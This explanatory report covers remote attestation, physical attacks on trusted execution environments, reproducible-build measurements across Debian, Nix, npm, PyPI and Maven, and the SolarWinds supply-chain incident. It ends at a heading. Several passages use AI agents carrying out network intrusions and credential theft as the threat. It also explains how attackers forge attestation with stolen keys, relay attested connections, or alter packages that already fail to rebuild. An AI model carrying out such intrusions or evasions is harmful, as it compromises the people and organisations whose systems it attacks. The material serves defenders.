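H is a hash function, and || means joining two values end to end.

Suppose the club's server loads its built-in firmware, then a boot loader, then the Linux kernel. Startup code hashes the firmware before running it, and each stage then hashes the next before running it. The table compares a normal start with one in which an intruder has altered the boot loader (the hashes are invented and shortened).

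| Component | Its hash, normal start | Register afterwards | Its hash, altered start | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0000… | – | 0000… |
| Firmware | a41e… | 7c02… | a41e… | 7c02… |
| Boot loader | 5b90… | 19fa… | e3d7… | c86b… |
| Kernel | 2f6c… | d350… | 2f6c… | 48e1… |

The kernel is the same in both cases, but the chip combines its hash with different earlier values, so the final values differ:

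H(19fa… || 2f6c…) = d350…

H(c86b… || 2f6c…) = 48e1…

The intruder can't undo this from inside the boot loader, because the firmware recorded the boot loader's hash before running it, and only a restart clears the register. The altered boot loader could submit a false hash for the kernel, but finding one that brings the register to d350… is infeasible.

Nothing measures the code that makes the first measurement. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) note in *Proof of Cloud* that this code is typically part of the firmware. An intruder who replaced it could record the hashes of clean components while running different ones.

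### From a boot record to a decision

Attestation involves three parties, for which Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, gives the standard names. The attester is the machine under examination, the verifier checks its report, and the relying party acts on the result. Suppose the club keeps its membership database encrypted, and a separate key service holds the key. The server is then the attester and the key service is the relying party:

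1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The server's TPM signs the register values together with the nonce.
3. The server returns the signed report and a log that lists the hash of each component.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the certificate that vouches for the TPM's key. It recalculates the register from the log and compares the listed hashes with its reference values.
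5. If everything matches, the key service sends the server the database key.

Without the nonce, an intruder could save a good report, alter the server and then send the saved report again. The relying party can act as the verifier, which leaves it one fewer party to trust.

### Reports from a trusted execution environment

A server rented from a cloud provider is usually a virtual machine that shares a physical computer with other customers' virtual machines. The provider's hypervisor, the program that runs them all, can normally read their memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine and isolate it from the hypervisor. Intel's older SGX does the same for part of a program, called an enclave.

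A TPM's boot record describes a physical machine, whereas a TEE's report describes only what is inside the protected part.

| | TPM boot record | Intel TDX report | AMD SEV-SNP report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The physical machine | One virtual machine | One virtual machine |
| State at launch | Firmware, boot loader, and operating system or hypervisor | The virtual machine's initial firmware | The virtual machine's launch image |
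| Measurements after launch | Software can add them | Software can add them to four registers | None |
| Provider's hypervisor | Included, if the startup process measures it | Left out | Left out |

Leaving out the hypervisor is deliberate, because the customer should not have to trust it. The customer trusts the processor and its maker's code instead, but that code can have flaws too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) points out that Intel wrote the TDX module, which enforces the isolation, in a language that is not memory-safe. A memory error in the module could expose the private memory of the virtual machines it protects.

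### Where reference values come from

A verifier has to know the expected hashes in advance. For SEV-SNP, anyone with the virtual machine's startup files can calculate the expected hash with sev-snp-measure, a public tool listed in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). But if a vendor supplied those files in compiled form, a match shows only that the machine loaded the vendor's files, not that they were built from source code that anyone can read. If the build is reproducible, outsiders can rebuild the files from the source and calculate the expected hash from them.

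Large cloud providers don't fully allow this. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer who builds TEE systems, Google publishes the firmware file for its protected virtual machines and signs the file's measurements. It doesn't publish the source, and nobody outside Google can reproduce the build. Microsoft's Azure adds a layer called a paravisor beneath the customer's operating system. Microsoft has published the paravisor's source but hasn't provided a way to show that the running copy was built from it. In both cases, the customer has to trust the provider about what the firmware or paravisor contains.

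A virtual machine's host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these tables can contain code that the kernel runs with access to private memory. The BadAML attack, described in the same review, exploits this. TDX can measure the tables, but Google published no signed reference values for them, so a customer could find that the firmware matched and still be running harmful code from the host.

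Reference values also need upkeep. While the company in the exposure-time example is deploying a fix, its verifier has to accept both the old hashes and the new ones. Once the fix is deployed, the company must delete the old hashes, or an intruder could restart a server with the vulnerable version and still pass attestation. If the company deletes them promptly, attestation helps enforce patching, because a forgotten server that still runs the old version can no longer get its keys.

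### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a phone decides whether to trust a server:

1. Apple adds the measurements of every software release to a public log, from which it can't remove an entry without detection.
2. Each server produces an attestation of the software it has loaded.
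3. The phone compares the attestation with the log and encrypts the request only for servers that match.
4. Researchers download the published software images and check them against the logged measurements.

The phone's check prevents Apple, or an intruder at Apple, from sending user data to a server running software that isn't in the log. Researchers may not be able to check the software until later, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish an image after logging it. A harmful release in the log could therefore receive user data before outsiders could examine it. Apple also publishes only part of the source code, so researchers have to study the rest as compiled programs.

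The design combines attestation with other protections. The servers run only code that Apple approved in advance, and nobody can add to the approved set while a server is running. Apple left out remote login, even for its own administrators, because criminals often log in with stolen administrator credentials. Since the measurements cover all the code, outsiders can check that remote login is absent. Restarting a server also destroys the keys to its data volume, so an intruder can't use data stored there to survive the restart.

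In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run on Google's machines, with Intel TDX and NVIDIA processors. Apple said it would also publish and attest the host's firmware and operating system, which goes further than an ordinary TDX report. It planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

### Flaws exploited after startup

If an intruder exploits a flaw in approved software after startup, the file on disk and its hash stay the same. *Responding to core PHP vulnerabilities CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619* (Betz and Popa, October 2026) covers two critical flaws that could let attackers run code on servers using PHP, a language that runs many websites. An attested server running the vulnerable version would have given the same report before and after a successful attack.

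Private Cloud Compute has also had flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher called Drinor received $150,000 for finding a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute's code. Such a flaw can let an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. Publishing software for inspection makes flaws like this easier to find, but attestation can't show that a server is free of them.

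Runtime measurement narrows the gap, because Linux can hash each program file before running it and add the hash to a TPM or TDX register. If an intruder installs and runs a new program, the register changes and the next report shows it. However, an intruder can often avoid adding an unfamiliar hash by working inside a running process or using tools that administrators installed. An intruder who takes over the kernel can also stop further recording, although the entries already in the register remain. On SEV-SNP the launch measurement never changes, so software inside the virtual machine has to keep any later record.

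Attestation can keep an altered server from reaching data if the server must pass the check to get its keys. A TPM can "seal" a key so that it releases the key only when its registers hold approved values, and a remote key service can apply the same rule. This works well against an altered boot loader, because the server never gets the database key. It does not help if an intruder compromises the server after it passes the check, because the server already has the key.

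The company can repeat the check and issue credentials that soon expire. Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes to copy the database, and the server must pass a new check every five minutes to keep its access. If the intrusion changed a measurement, the agent would have at most five minutes and could copy about a quarter of the data. This works only if another machine, such as a separate database server, refuses expired credentials. The key to an encrypted disk can't expire in the same way, because an intruder can keep a copy.

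Checks could be even more frequent. Sakurai cites a measurement by Rezabek and colleagues of about 550 milliseconds for a physical TPM to produce a report. Producing one every 30 seconds would keep the chip busy for less than 2 per cent of the time. Checks at that interval would be frequent enough to interrupt an agent like the one in Argentina, which needed 17 minutes to obtain credential hashes after changing tactics. They would still miss an intrusion that changed nothing the system measures, and credential theft with existing tools may well be such a case. No published experiment appears to have tested how quickly such a system would cut off an AI intruder.

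A verifier that cuts servers off automatically will also lock out healthy ones if somebody installs a legitimate update before adding its hash to the reference values. Defenders need other methods for intrusions that leave measurements unchanged. Mandiant (2026) recommends monitoring behaviour in real time, which can reveal a server that is running approved software but copying far more records than usual.

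### Physical attacks on TEEs

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board between a server's memory and the rest of the machine.

| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Equipment and access |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Access to SGX memory, and false SEV-SNP attestation | Under €50, with limited access to the motherboard |
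| WireTap | An SGX attestation key, within 45 minutes | Under $1,000, with access to a server that uses DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel attestation keys that work for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from a program inside an AMD-protected virtual machine | Under $1,000, with access to a server that uses newer DDR5 memory and control of its operating system |

KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, said an attacker might reach a motherboard through maintenance staff or government surveillance, for example, and that the attack would leave no trace. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the threat models for these products had always excluded physical attacks. WireTap's researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), described their attack as mainly a threat to confidentiality and Battering RAM as mostly a threat to integrity.

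All three attacks exploit a design choice in server processors, which encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address gives the same encrypted result as long as the key stays the same, and someone who can watch or manipulate the memory can exploit this repetition. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's earlier memory encryption for personal computers avoided this repetition but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, while servers needed up to a terabyte.

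Before this work, a published estimate had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs often argued that the attacks were practical only in a laboratory. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attack itself takes three minutes according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) and about 15 according to the engineer's review, so it would fit into a maintenance visit.

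The vendors don't plan to fix the processors now in use. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that Intel said WireTap was outside its threat model. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't repair the memory encryption with a microcode update. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. A company that buys a server today should therefore assume that anyone who can open the case can defeat its TEE.

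### What a stolen attestation key allows

Stealing an attestation key is more dangerous than stealing the contents of one server's memory, because the thief can sign a report containing any hashes and any nonce. The verifier's checks then all succeed even though no protected machine exists. Chuang and colleagues forged reports this way with stolen Intel keys and presented an attestation from an NVIDIA processor in another computer as their own. They passed both the Intel and NVIDIA checks while running programs with no TEE protection.

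One compromised machine can affect a whole network. Secret, a blockchain system, gave all its validators the same master key and relied on SGX to protect each copy. Chuang and colleagues obtained this key by attacking a single node. Owners of such machines can have a financial reason to attack them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the infrastructure behind nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum, a large blockchain, uses trusted computing.

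Vendors can revoke a stolen key only after they learn of the theft. TEE.fail demonstrated an automated service that produced false reports with a genuine key, and Intel responded by updating its revocation lists. A verifier using an older copy of the lists would still accept the false reports.

### Proving where a machine is

Until processors change, defenders can ask for evidence that a machine is in a building where attackers can't open it. Sakurai compares several ways to provide this evidence.

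| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD certifies a signing key that belongs to a registered cloud provider | Works only for SEV-SNP, and mainly for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner signs the machine's identification number | Works only for Intel machines |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider certifies a TPM, and the design ties the TEE's report to it | Depends on the security of the TPM as well |
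| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations keep a joint register of chips and their locations | Needs costly inspections and a majority vote for each addition |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation signs the identification numbers of its own chips | Depends on that organisation's physical security |

A list of approved chips can stop even an attacker with a stolen key. The processor maker's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from, so the certificate for a key from the attacker's own server identifies a chip that isn't on the list. Sakurai found that this check added 5.2 milliseconds with TDX. The organisation has to remove machines from its list when it sells them. For a company with its own servers or one trusted provider, this precaution takes little effort and has a clear benefit.

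None of these methods stops an employee who has access to the building. Apple tries to limit that risk by recording detailed images of each server's components during manufacture and fitting a tamper switch. It also hides users' identities from the system that distributes requests, so that someone who has compromised one server can't steer a chosen person's data to it. For its machines at Google, Apple keeps a ledger of approved hardware. Where a compromised component could leak user data, Apple requires attestation based on at least two independent vendors, so an attacker with a stolen Intel key would also need to defeat another vendor's protection.

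Adding operators strengthens integrity but weakens confidentiality, as *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* also notes. If three operators run the same calculation, a false result goes unnoticed only if an attacker controls all three. But if all three hold the same secret, the attacker needs to control only one to get it. The club could use several independent machines to check a build's integrity, but it should not give each of them a copy of its membership records.

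### What a remote intruder can use

An AI agent that attacks over the internet can't put a circuit board inside a server in a guarded data centre. The physical attacks are therefore a minor concern in the intrusions that CrowdStrike and Google described, where ordinary flaws and stolen passwords are far easier to use.

Physical attacks can still help someone who never goes near the victim's building. An attacker can extract an attestation key from a server they own, then use it to imitate an approved machine to a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel chip. If the attacker can also get the key service to communicate with the false machine, the service will hand over its secrets. The verifier can prevent this by accepting only chips on an approved list.

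*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The researchers first had to take control of the processor's built-in security unit, so a remote intruder would probably need deep control of the host before trying this. For companies whose servers are physically secure, the attack is still more relevant than TEE.fail.

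An intruder can also redirect the user's connection without tampering with the genuine server. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption for internet connections. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the researchers tested seven ways to bind an attestation report to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from relaying a genuine report while receiving the user's data elsewhere. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

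*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an intruder with stolen operational credentials or control over network routing could read each request and pass it to the real service. Users might not notice, because the answers are correct. Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch, which attests the server's temporary key for the current connection and holds back the user's data until the check succeeds.

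Sakurai argues that diverting a connection to another machine with the same approved software is harmless unless the attacker can physically reach that machine. The argument excludes flaws in the approved software, the kind remote intruders use most. If an agent has exploited such a flaw on one machine, that machine's measurements may still match the approved values, and a connection diverted to it is no longer private. Binding the report to the connection lets the user identify which machine is answering, but not whether an intruder has taken it over since startup.

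Attestation can keep keys from a server that loads a tampered file, provided that the reference value came from an honest build. It doesn't detect malicious source code that was built into the approved file. It can keep unpatched servers away from sensitive data, but only after the company has updated its reference values. If the membership database accepts the administrator's password only from a machine that passes attestation, a thief can't use the stolen password from another computer, but an agent that has already taken over the approved machine can still use it.

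## Measurements of how much software can be rebuilt and checked

For much published software, outsiders can't yet repeat the build to check where an approved hash came from. Their chances of doing so depend mainly on whether the distributor builds the packages itself, as Debian does, or accepts finished files from developers, as npm and PyPI do.

### Projects that run their own builds

In the first mass rebuild of Debian, in September 2013, 24 per cent of packages were reproducible. By mid-2026, the Reproducible Builds project listed 95.4 per cent of packages (36,485) as reproducible in forky, the next Debian release, when built for standard PC processors. Another 3.3 per cent gave different results when rebuilt, and 0.9 per cent failed to build. Volunteers achieved most of the rise by removing dates, file paths and similar differences, package by package.

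These figures come from a stress test, in which the project builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. Another service, reproduce.debian.net, tries to rebuild the files that Debian distributes, using Debian's records of the original build. Gevers argues that this second test is the one that matters to users because it covers the files they install, while noting that some people call it the easy test.

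In May 2026, Debian partly made reproducibility a condition of release, with a rule that covers new packages and updates but doesn't remove older packages that were never reproducible. Levsen (2026), in *bits from the release team (Debian)*, welcomed the rule but expected that it would take a few more years until all 42,000 source packages in a release are reproducible on all eight types of processor.

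A high average can still leave a whole system unchecked. With the repro-threshold tool, an installation succeeds only if rebuilders have also confirmed every dependency. If each package had an independent 0.954 chance of matching, the chance that 100 packages all match would be

0.954^100 ≈ 0.009

or less than 1 per cent. Failures aren't really independent, and some small systems do much better. In June, Reproducible Builds reported that the basic container image of Debian's development version had become fully reproducible.

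Nix records build environments even more completely. In a 2025 study, Julien Malka, Stefano Zacchiroli and Théo Zimmermann rebuilt more than 700,000 packages from Nixpkgs, using versions from 2017 to 2023. More than 99 per cent of the packages still built, according to *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (Nanni, Malka and colleagues, 2026). Newer packages matched their original files more often than old ones. This could mean that packagers had improved or that old packages had become harder to reproduce, and the study had no earlier test results to show which.

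A follow-up report by the same three researchers, which Reproducible Builds summarised in June 2026, found that up to 93 per cent of packages matched bit for bit in 2024. The rate was much lower in the early years, even though Nix already kept full records of its build environments, so such records aren't enough on their own to make the results identical.

F-Droid, a repository of open-source Android apps, has the earlier test results that the Nix study lacked. Nanni and colleagues took 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had already reproduced successfully, the oldest from 2018, and tried again. They recreated four generations of F-Droid's build machines to give the old versions a fair chance. They managed to rebuild 83.7 per cent, and 94 per cent of those still matched:

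0.837 × 0.94 ≈ 0.79

About a fifth of the versions that had once passed no longer did. Missing dependencies caused 76 per cent of the failed rebuilds, and in another 10 per cent the app's own source had disappeared. The sample left out more than 16,000 versions that F-Droid had marked as unreproducible, so the 79 per cent that still passed isn't an overall rate for F-Droid.

It is therefore best to rebuild software soon after its release and to keep copies of its dependencies. If a later rebuild does not match the published file, but that file still has the hash that an uncompromised rebuild once matched, nobody has altered the file since, and the difference must come from the later rebuild.

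The Go programming language has the best record. Since version 1.21, released in August 2023, its compiler and related tools have been identical no matter what kind of computer builds them. The software developer Andrew Ayer has independently checked more than 2,600 builds of these tools, and every one matched. This is valuable because everyone who rebuilds a Go program depends on the same compiler. However, a single team achieved this with control of the whole toolchain, and the result doesn't extend to every program written in Go. A program that includes C code, for example, can vary with the C compiler on the developer's machine.

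### Four registries where developers build their own packages

Solarin and colleagues tested 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI, Crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby), taking the latest version of each as of May 2026. They wrote a program called AVP that relies only on public information and needs no human help:

1. **Find the source.** AVP looks for the exact revision in the package's provenance, if it has any, or in the package itself. Otherwise it searches the project's repository for a tag, a label that developers attach to a revision, with the right version number. If there is none, it looks for a change that mentions the version number, made between seven days before the upload and two days after. As a last resort, it takes the latest revision before the upload.
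2. **Rebuild the package.** AVP reads the required tools from the project's files, installs them, fixes the date and runs the registry's standard build commands.
3. **Compare the files.** AVP reports the strictest level of equality that the two files reach: identical bytes, identical contents or identical code.

The table covers packages without provenance and counts a match at any of the three levels. The last column multiplies the two before it.

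| Registry | Rebuilds completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Packages checked end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

If the tennis club's booking service has 60 npm dependencies and they resemble this sample, an outsider could confirm about 16 of them.

These figures leave out packages with no link to a public repository, which made up 14.7 to 42.4 per cent of packages, depending on the registry. If npm falls within that range, the share an outsider could check drops to between 16 and 23 per cent. But a better program might succeed on packages where AVP failed, so more may be checkable than these results show.

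Random variation between builds is not the main obstacle. AVP built each package twice, and the two builds matched each other at least 93 per cent of the time on every registry. In an earlier study, Giacomo Benedetti and colleagues (2025) built packages repeatedly under varied conditions, and every npm and Crates.io package in their sample was reproducible. Crates.io did best in AVP's tests largely because Rust's packaging tool writes the source revision into the package.

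Matching tags to version numbers is a common but unreliable way to find a package's source. In July, Reproducible Builds summarised a study by Yan Li and colleagues of 2,984 popular PyPI packages, in which methods based on tags failed for 15 per cent. The study's own tool, VCAligner, does not use tags and compares the contents of the published files with the project's whole history. This reduced the number of source changes to inspect from over 10.3 million to under 65,000.

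### How much provenance helps

Provenance records the source revision, so it should solve the problem of finding the source, but Solarin and colleagues found it on only 2.0 to 6.6 per cent of packages, depending on the registry. The share of uploads with provenance may be higher, because active projects publish more often and abandoned ones never add it.

Packages with provenance did much better in the tests. On npm, AVP completed 72.4 per cent of their rebuilds, and 73.2 per cent of those matched, for an end-to-end rate of 53 per cent, about twice that of packages without provenance. Projects that adopt provenance may also be better run, so Solarin and colleagues tested the same packages again while ignoring the provenance. The table shows the effect of using provenance separately from the effect of differences between the projects.

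| Registry | Gain from using the provenance record | Advantage these packages had without it |
|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 0.8 points | 18.2 points |
| npm | 1.5 points | 24.5 points |
| PyPI | 3.6 points | 39.9 points |
| RubyGems | −0.9 points | 16.5 points |

Most of the advantage therefore came from how these projects build and release software. The direct gain of at most 3.6 points may underestimate how much provenance could help badly organised projects, because the projects tested usually had tidy tags that let AVP find their source without provenance. A project with no tags would have more to gain, but would probably also have more of the other problems that prevent a match.

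Provenance usually also names the build instructions file, so a rebuilder could try rerunning the project's own release process. Solarin and colleagues tried this on 105 npm packages and 105 from Crates.io, and improved the result for only five. Even packages that were otherwise easy to reproduce failed to build this way about nine times in ten. The one mismatch that became a match did so because the instructions specified an exact compiler version. This suggests that registries should record build tool versions as well as the source revision.

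Google runs a rebuilding service, OSS Rebuild, which works out build instructions for popular packages and publishes signed results. Solarin and colleagues ran OSS Rebuild and AVP on the same 600 popular packages from Crates.io, npm and PyPI. AVP verified 55 per cent and OSS Rebuild 26 per cent. OSS Rebuild did worse partly because it didn't already cover half of the packages. Of the 100 uncovered packages from Crates.io, AVP verified 74 and OSS Rebuild none.

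OSS Rebuild did better than AVP on the npm packages it covered, verifying 46 per cent against AVP's 39 per cent, because it had specific instructions for projects with complicated builds. AVP's developers made the comparison, and they accept that more expert use of OSS Rebuild might have improved its score. Using both programs would have verified only 61 per cent of the packages, even though these were popular.

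### One sample of Python packages, several success rates

Dietrich and White tested popular PyPI releases with OSS Rebuild and with Macaron, a similar tool from Oracle. They began with 12,180 releases and removed 1,731 that contained compiled components, because neither tool could rebuild those. Rebuilding the other 10,449 with both tools took about 24 days on one computer.

| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
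|---|---|---|
| Releases rebuilt | 7,106 (68.0% of all) | 5,908 (56.5% of all) |
| Identical bytes | 1,092 (15.4% of rebuilds) | 1,131 (19.1% of rebuilds) |
| Confirmed to use the same source | 5,960 (83.9% of rebuilds) | 5,541 (93.8% of rebuilds) |
| Equivalent after normalisation | 3,588 (60.2% of those with confirmed source) | 4,374 (78.9% of those with confirmed source) |

Normalisation here means a comparison with daleq4py, which ignores harmless differences. It raises the number of acceptable rebuilds three- or fourfold.

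The percentages also depend on the denominator, so a vendor could truthfully quote several different success rates for Macaron. Its 1,092 identical files are 15.4 per cent of its completed rebuilds but 10.5 per cent of the releases it attempted. Its 3,588 equivalent files are 60.2 per cent of the rebuilds with confirmed source but 34.3 per cent of all attempted releases.

Some failures had little to do with the packages. OSS Rebuild failed to rebuild 343 releases because it looked for a folder under a slightly different name from the one the package used. For example, it looked for a folder name with a capital P in Pygments 2.18.0, but the package used a lowercase one. Improving the tool could fix such failures quickly, but a missing source repository is much harder to replace.

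### Java packages on Maven Central

Maven Central, the main registry for Java, has had less attention. In *AROMA+*, Keshani, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) took one random version of each of about 480,000 packages. For 32 per cent, their program could find the source, a matching tag and the build tool, the minimum for an automatic rebuild attempt. They then tried to rebuild 600 packages, of which 12 per cent matched completely and 39 per cent at least partly. Their list of packages dates from May 2023, so the results may miss later improvements.

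The 600 packages were not chosen at random, which probably raised the success rate. In five of the six groups of 100, the packages were already on a list maintained by the volunteer project Reproducible Central, or their developers had used settings meant to make builds reproducible. The definition of a complete match lowered the rate, because every published file had to be identical, including the archive of source code that often accompanies a Java program. In one group, 48 of 96 rebuilds matched everything except that archive, and only ten matched everything.

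Keshani and colleagues estimate that their method could reproduce about 1.6 million of Maven Central's ten million releases. The estimate is too generous. It assumes that the 600 packages are typical, includes partial matches, and adds the 12 per cent to the 39 per cent, which appears to count the complete matches twice. If only complete matches count, the same calculation gives

0.32 × 0.12 × 10,000,000 = 384,000

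Google and Oracle rebuild popular Java packages for their customers and publish the source they used. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (Dietrich, 2026) compared that source with the source on Maven Central. For 85 releases of 28 packages, the two differed by more than comments and formatting, mainly because some build tools generate new source code while they run.

The networking library netty records its version and source revision in its code. The original build shortened the revision to 5f56a03, while Google's rebuild wrote 5f56a03bcb. In another case, ten builds of the same project showed that the tool ANTLR could write the same checks in a different order each time. For three packages, the original developers and the rebuilders had apparently used different revisions. Dietrich chose these releases because their source differed, so they can show why such differences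 arise but not how often.

### Why the percentages don't form a league table

Debian's 95.4 per cent and Maven's 12 per cent come from studies that measured different things, so the figures cannot be used to rank the two.

| Figure | Sample | Files compared | Standard of equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian, 95.4% | Every package in forky | Two test builds | Identical bytes |
| Nixpkgs, up to 93% | Packages from 2024 | A later rebuild and the original output | Identical bytes |
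| F-Droid, 94% | Rebuilt versions that had matched before | A later rebuild and the published file | Identical bytes |
| npm, 52.9% | Completed rebuilds of packages with a repository but no provenance | A rebuild and the published file | Identical code or stricter |
| PyPI, 15.4% and 19.1% | Completed rebuilds of popular releases without compiled components | A rebuild and the published file | Identical bytes |
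| Maven, 12% | 600 packages in six selected groups | A rebuild and all published files | Identical bytes for every file |

The two PyPI studies show how much the method of measurement can affect the result. Solarin and colleagues matched 64.6 per cent of completed rebuilds for packages without provenance, while Dietrich and White matched fewer than 20 per cent. Dietrich and White required identical bytes, but Solarin and colleagues also accepted packages with the same code and different descriptions. The studies also used different samples and rebuilding programs.

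Comparisons within a single study are safer than comparisons across studies. The large gap between Crates.io and npm in Solarin and colleagues' tests is probably real, because the same program tested both registries by the same rules. The difference between centrally built distributions and developer-built packages is also too large and consistent to result from differing definitions alone.

### Common causes of failure

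Many rebuilds fail before they produce anything to compare. In Dietrich and White's tests, 41.9 per cent of Macaron's failures occurred because it could not identify or reach the source repository. Other rebuilds fail because a dependency has disappeared or the build needs a tool that the project's files don't mention.

When a rebuild finishes but doesn't match the original, the cause is often a step that the rebuilder didn't know about. Three problems made up 61 per cent of the causes that Solarin and colleagues identified: the rebuild used a different version of a tool or dependency, the project's release process changed the source before building, or that process generated extra files. Packages with compiled components are especially difficult to reproduce because the output can depend on the exact compiler, its settings and the type of computer. A package's size and popularity made little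 difference.

Developers could prevent many of these failures by pinning the versions of their build tools and moving hidden release steps into the standard build instructions. Registries could help by storing the tool versions and build instructions with each package. AI agents may also make failed builds easier to diagnose.

### How much a mismatch tells a defender

If honest packages often fail to match, a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. Let p be the share of releases that an intruder has altered and f the share of honest releases that fail to match. If every altered release also fails to match, the chance that a mismatch comes from an attack is

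P(altered | mismatch) = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose that intruders have altered ten of 100,000 releases, so p is 0.0001. On npm, 47.1 per cent of completed rebuilds did not match in Solarin and colleagues' sample without provenance. If nearly all of those packages were honest, the result is

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.471) ≈ 0.0002

or about one in 4,700. The table repeats the calculation with other failure rates. All rows assume that a rebuild finished for each of the 100,000 releases. The last row uses an invented rate for packages whose earlier versions have always matched.

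| Type of check | Honest releases that don't match | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI with OSS Rebuild, identical bytes | 80.9% | About 80,900 | 1 in 8,090 |
| npm with AVP, identical code or stricter | 47.1% | About 47,100 | 1 in 4,710 |
| PyPI with OSS Rebuild, after normalisation | 21.1% | About 21,100 | 1 in 2,110 |
| Debian's stress test | 3.3% | About 3,300 | 1 in 330 |
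| Packages with a perfect record | 0.5% | About 500 | 1 in 51 |

At half an hour per alarm, an engineer would spend about 23,500 hours on the npm packages, or some 13 working years. The Debian packages would take about 1,650 hours, or nearly one working year. An AI-run intrusion that takes minutes would be over long before the engineer reached the compromised package in either queue.

A mismatch on npm roughly doubles the odds that somebody has altered a package, while one in Debian multiplies them by about 30. Raising the match rate is therefore worthwhile even when it is already high. If Debian reduced its failures from 3.3 per cent to 0.5, investigators would examine about one-seventh as many false alarms for each real attack.

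The figure of ten altered releases is an assumption, because none of these studies estimated the true number. Almost all looked for technical causes of failure, not intruders. Dietrich and White state that they don't treat the mismatches in their data as signs of malicious activity. Registries also tend to remove malicious versions once somebody reports them, so a sample of current packages would contain few even if attacks were common. The studies can't show how often or how quickly rebuilding would have caught a real attack.

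A study by Yiseul Choi and colleagues, which Reproducible Builds summarised in June, is a partial exception. It used 100 real container images to test whether consumers could detect tampering by regenerating an image's SBOM and comparing hashes, and the comparison revealed the changes. This result supports the method under test conditions but does not show how many false alarms it would cause across a whole registry.

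An average rate can also overstate the protection against an intruder who chooses the target. Anyone can run AVP or OSS Rebuild to find out which packages never match. Altering one of those triggers no new alarm, because the package was already failing. If a package manager accepts software that nobody has managed to rebuild, the 27 per cent of npm packages that AVP could check may be safer, but the intruder can use the other 73 per cent.

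Rejecting every unconfirmed package would close that gap, but it would make most npm packages unusable. For now, it makes more sense to block a release when earlier versions have matched and the new one doesn't, as Debian does for updates to packages in its testing collection. Past results are a useful guide for many packages. Nanni and colleagues found that 66 per cent of F-Droid apps had either matched in every version tested or never matched at all, while 11 per cent had switched repeatedly between matching and not matching. If an app has always matched, one failure is a good reason to delay the update until somebody has examined it.

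## Supply-chain incidents as tests of each defence

Investigators have documented several real attacks well enough to work out what each practice would have done if the victim or the registry had enforced it at the time. In each attack, the practice could have blocked the malicious artifact before installation, exposed it afterwards or made no difference.

Testing defences against past incidents makes every defence look more effective than it would have been. Somebody looking back already knows which package to check, while a rebuilder at the time would also have had thousands of harmless mismatches to examine. Attackers would have planned around any defence that everybody used. Famous attacks are also an unrepresentative sample, because they are the ones that somebody found in widely installed software. The sample leaves out attacks that nobody has found and most of those that a registry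 stopped within a minute.

### SolarWinds: a change made during the build

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring networks. Intruders got into the company's build system, and from March 2020 its official Orion updates contained a backdoor. About 18,000 customers received them. The intruders then broke into the networks of a much smaller number of these customers, including several US government departments. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor that December while investigating an intrusion into its own network.

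Malware on SolarWinds's build machine waited for an Orion build to start, replaced one source file with an altered copy and put the original back afterwards. Developers who read the repository saw nothing wrong, and the company signed the result with its genuine key.

Building the same source on a machine the intruders did not control would have given a different result. *Reproducible Builds*, a May 2024 post on the Firstyear blog, argues instead that compromised build machines would reproduce the same compromised program. Its author maintains the Rust programming language's packages for openSUSE, a Linux distribution. The argument holds only if the intruders control every builder.

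Customers could not have made the comparison because Orion's source code is private, so SolarWinds or an auditor with access would have had to do it. Provenance would have added little, because the pipeline would have signed a record naming the right source.

### XZ Utils: a release archive that differed from the repository

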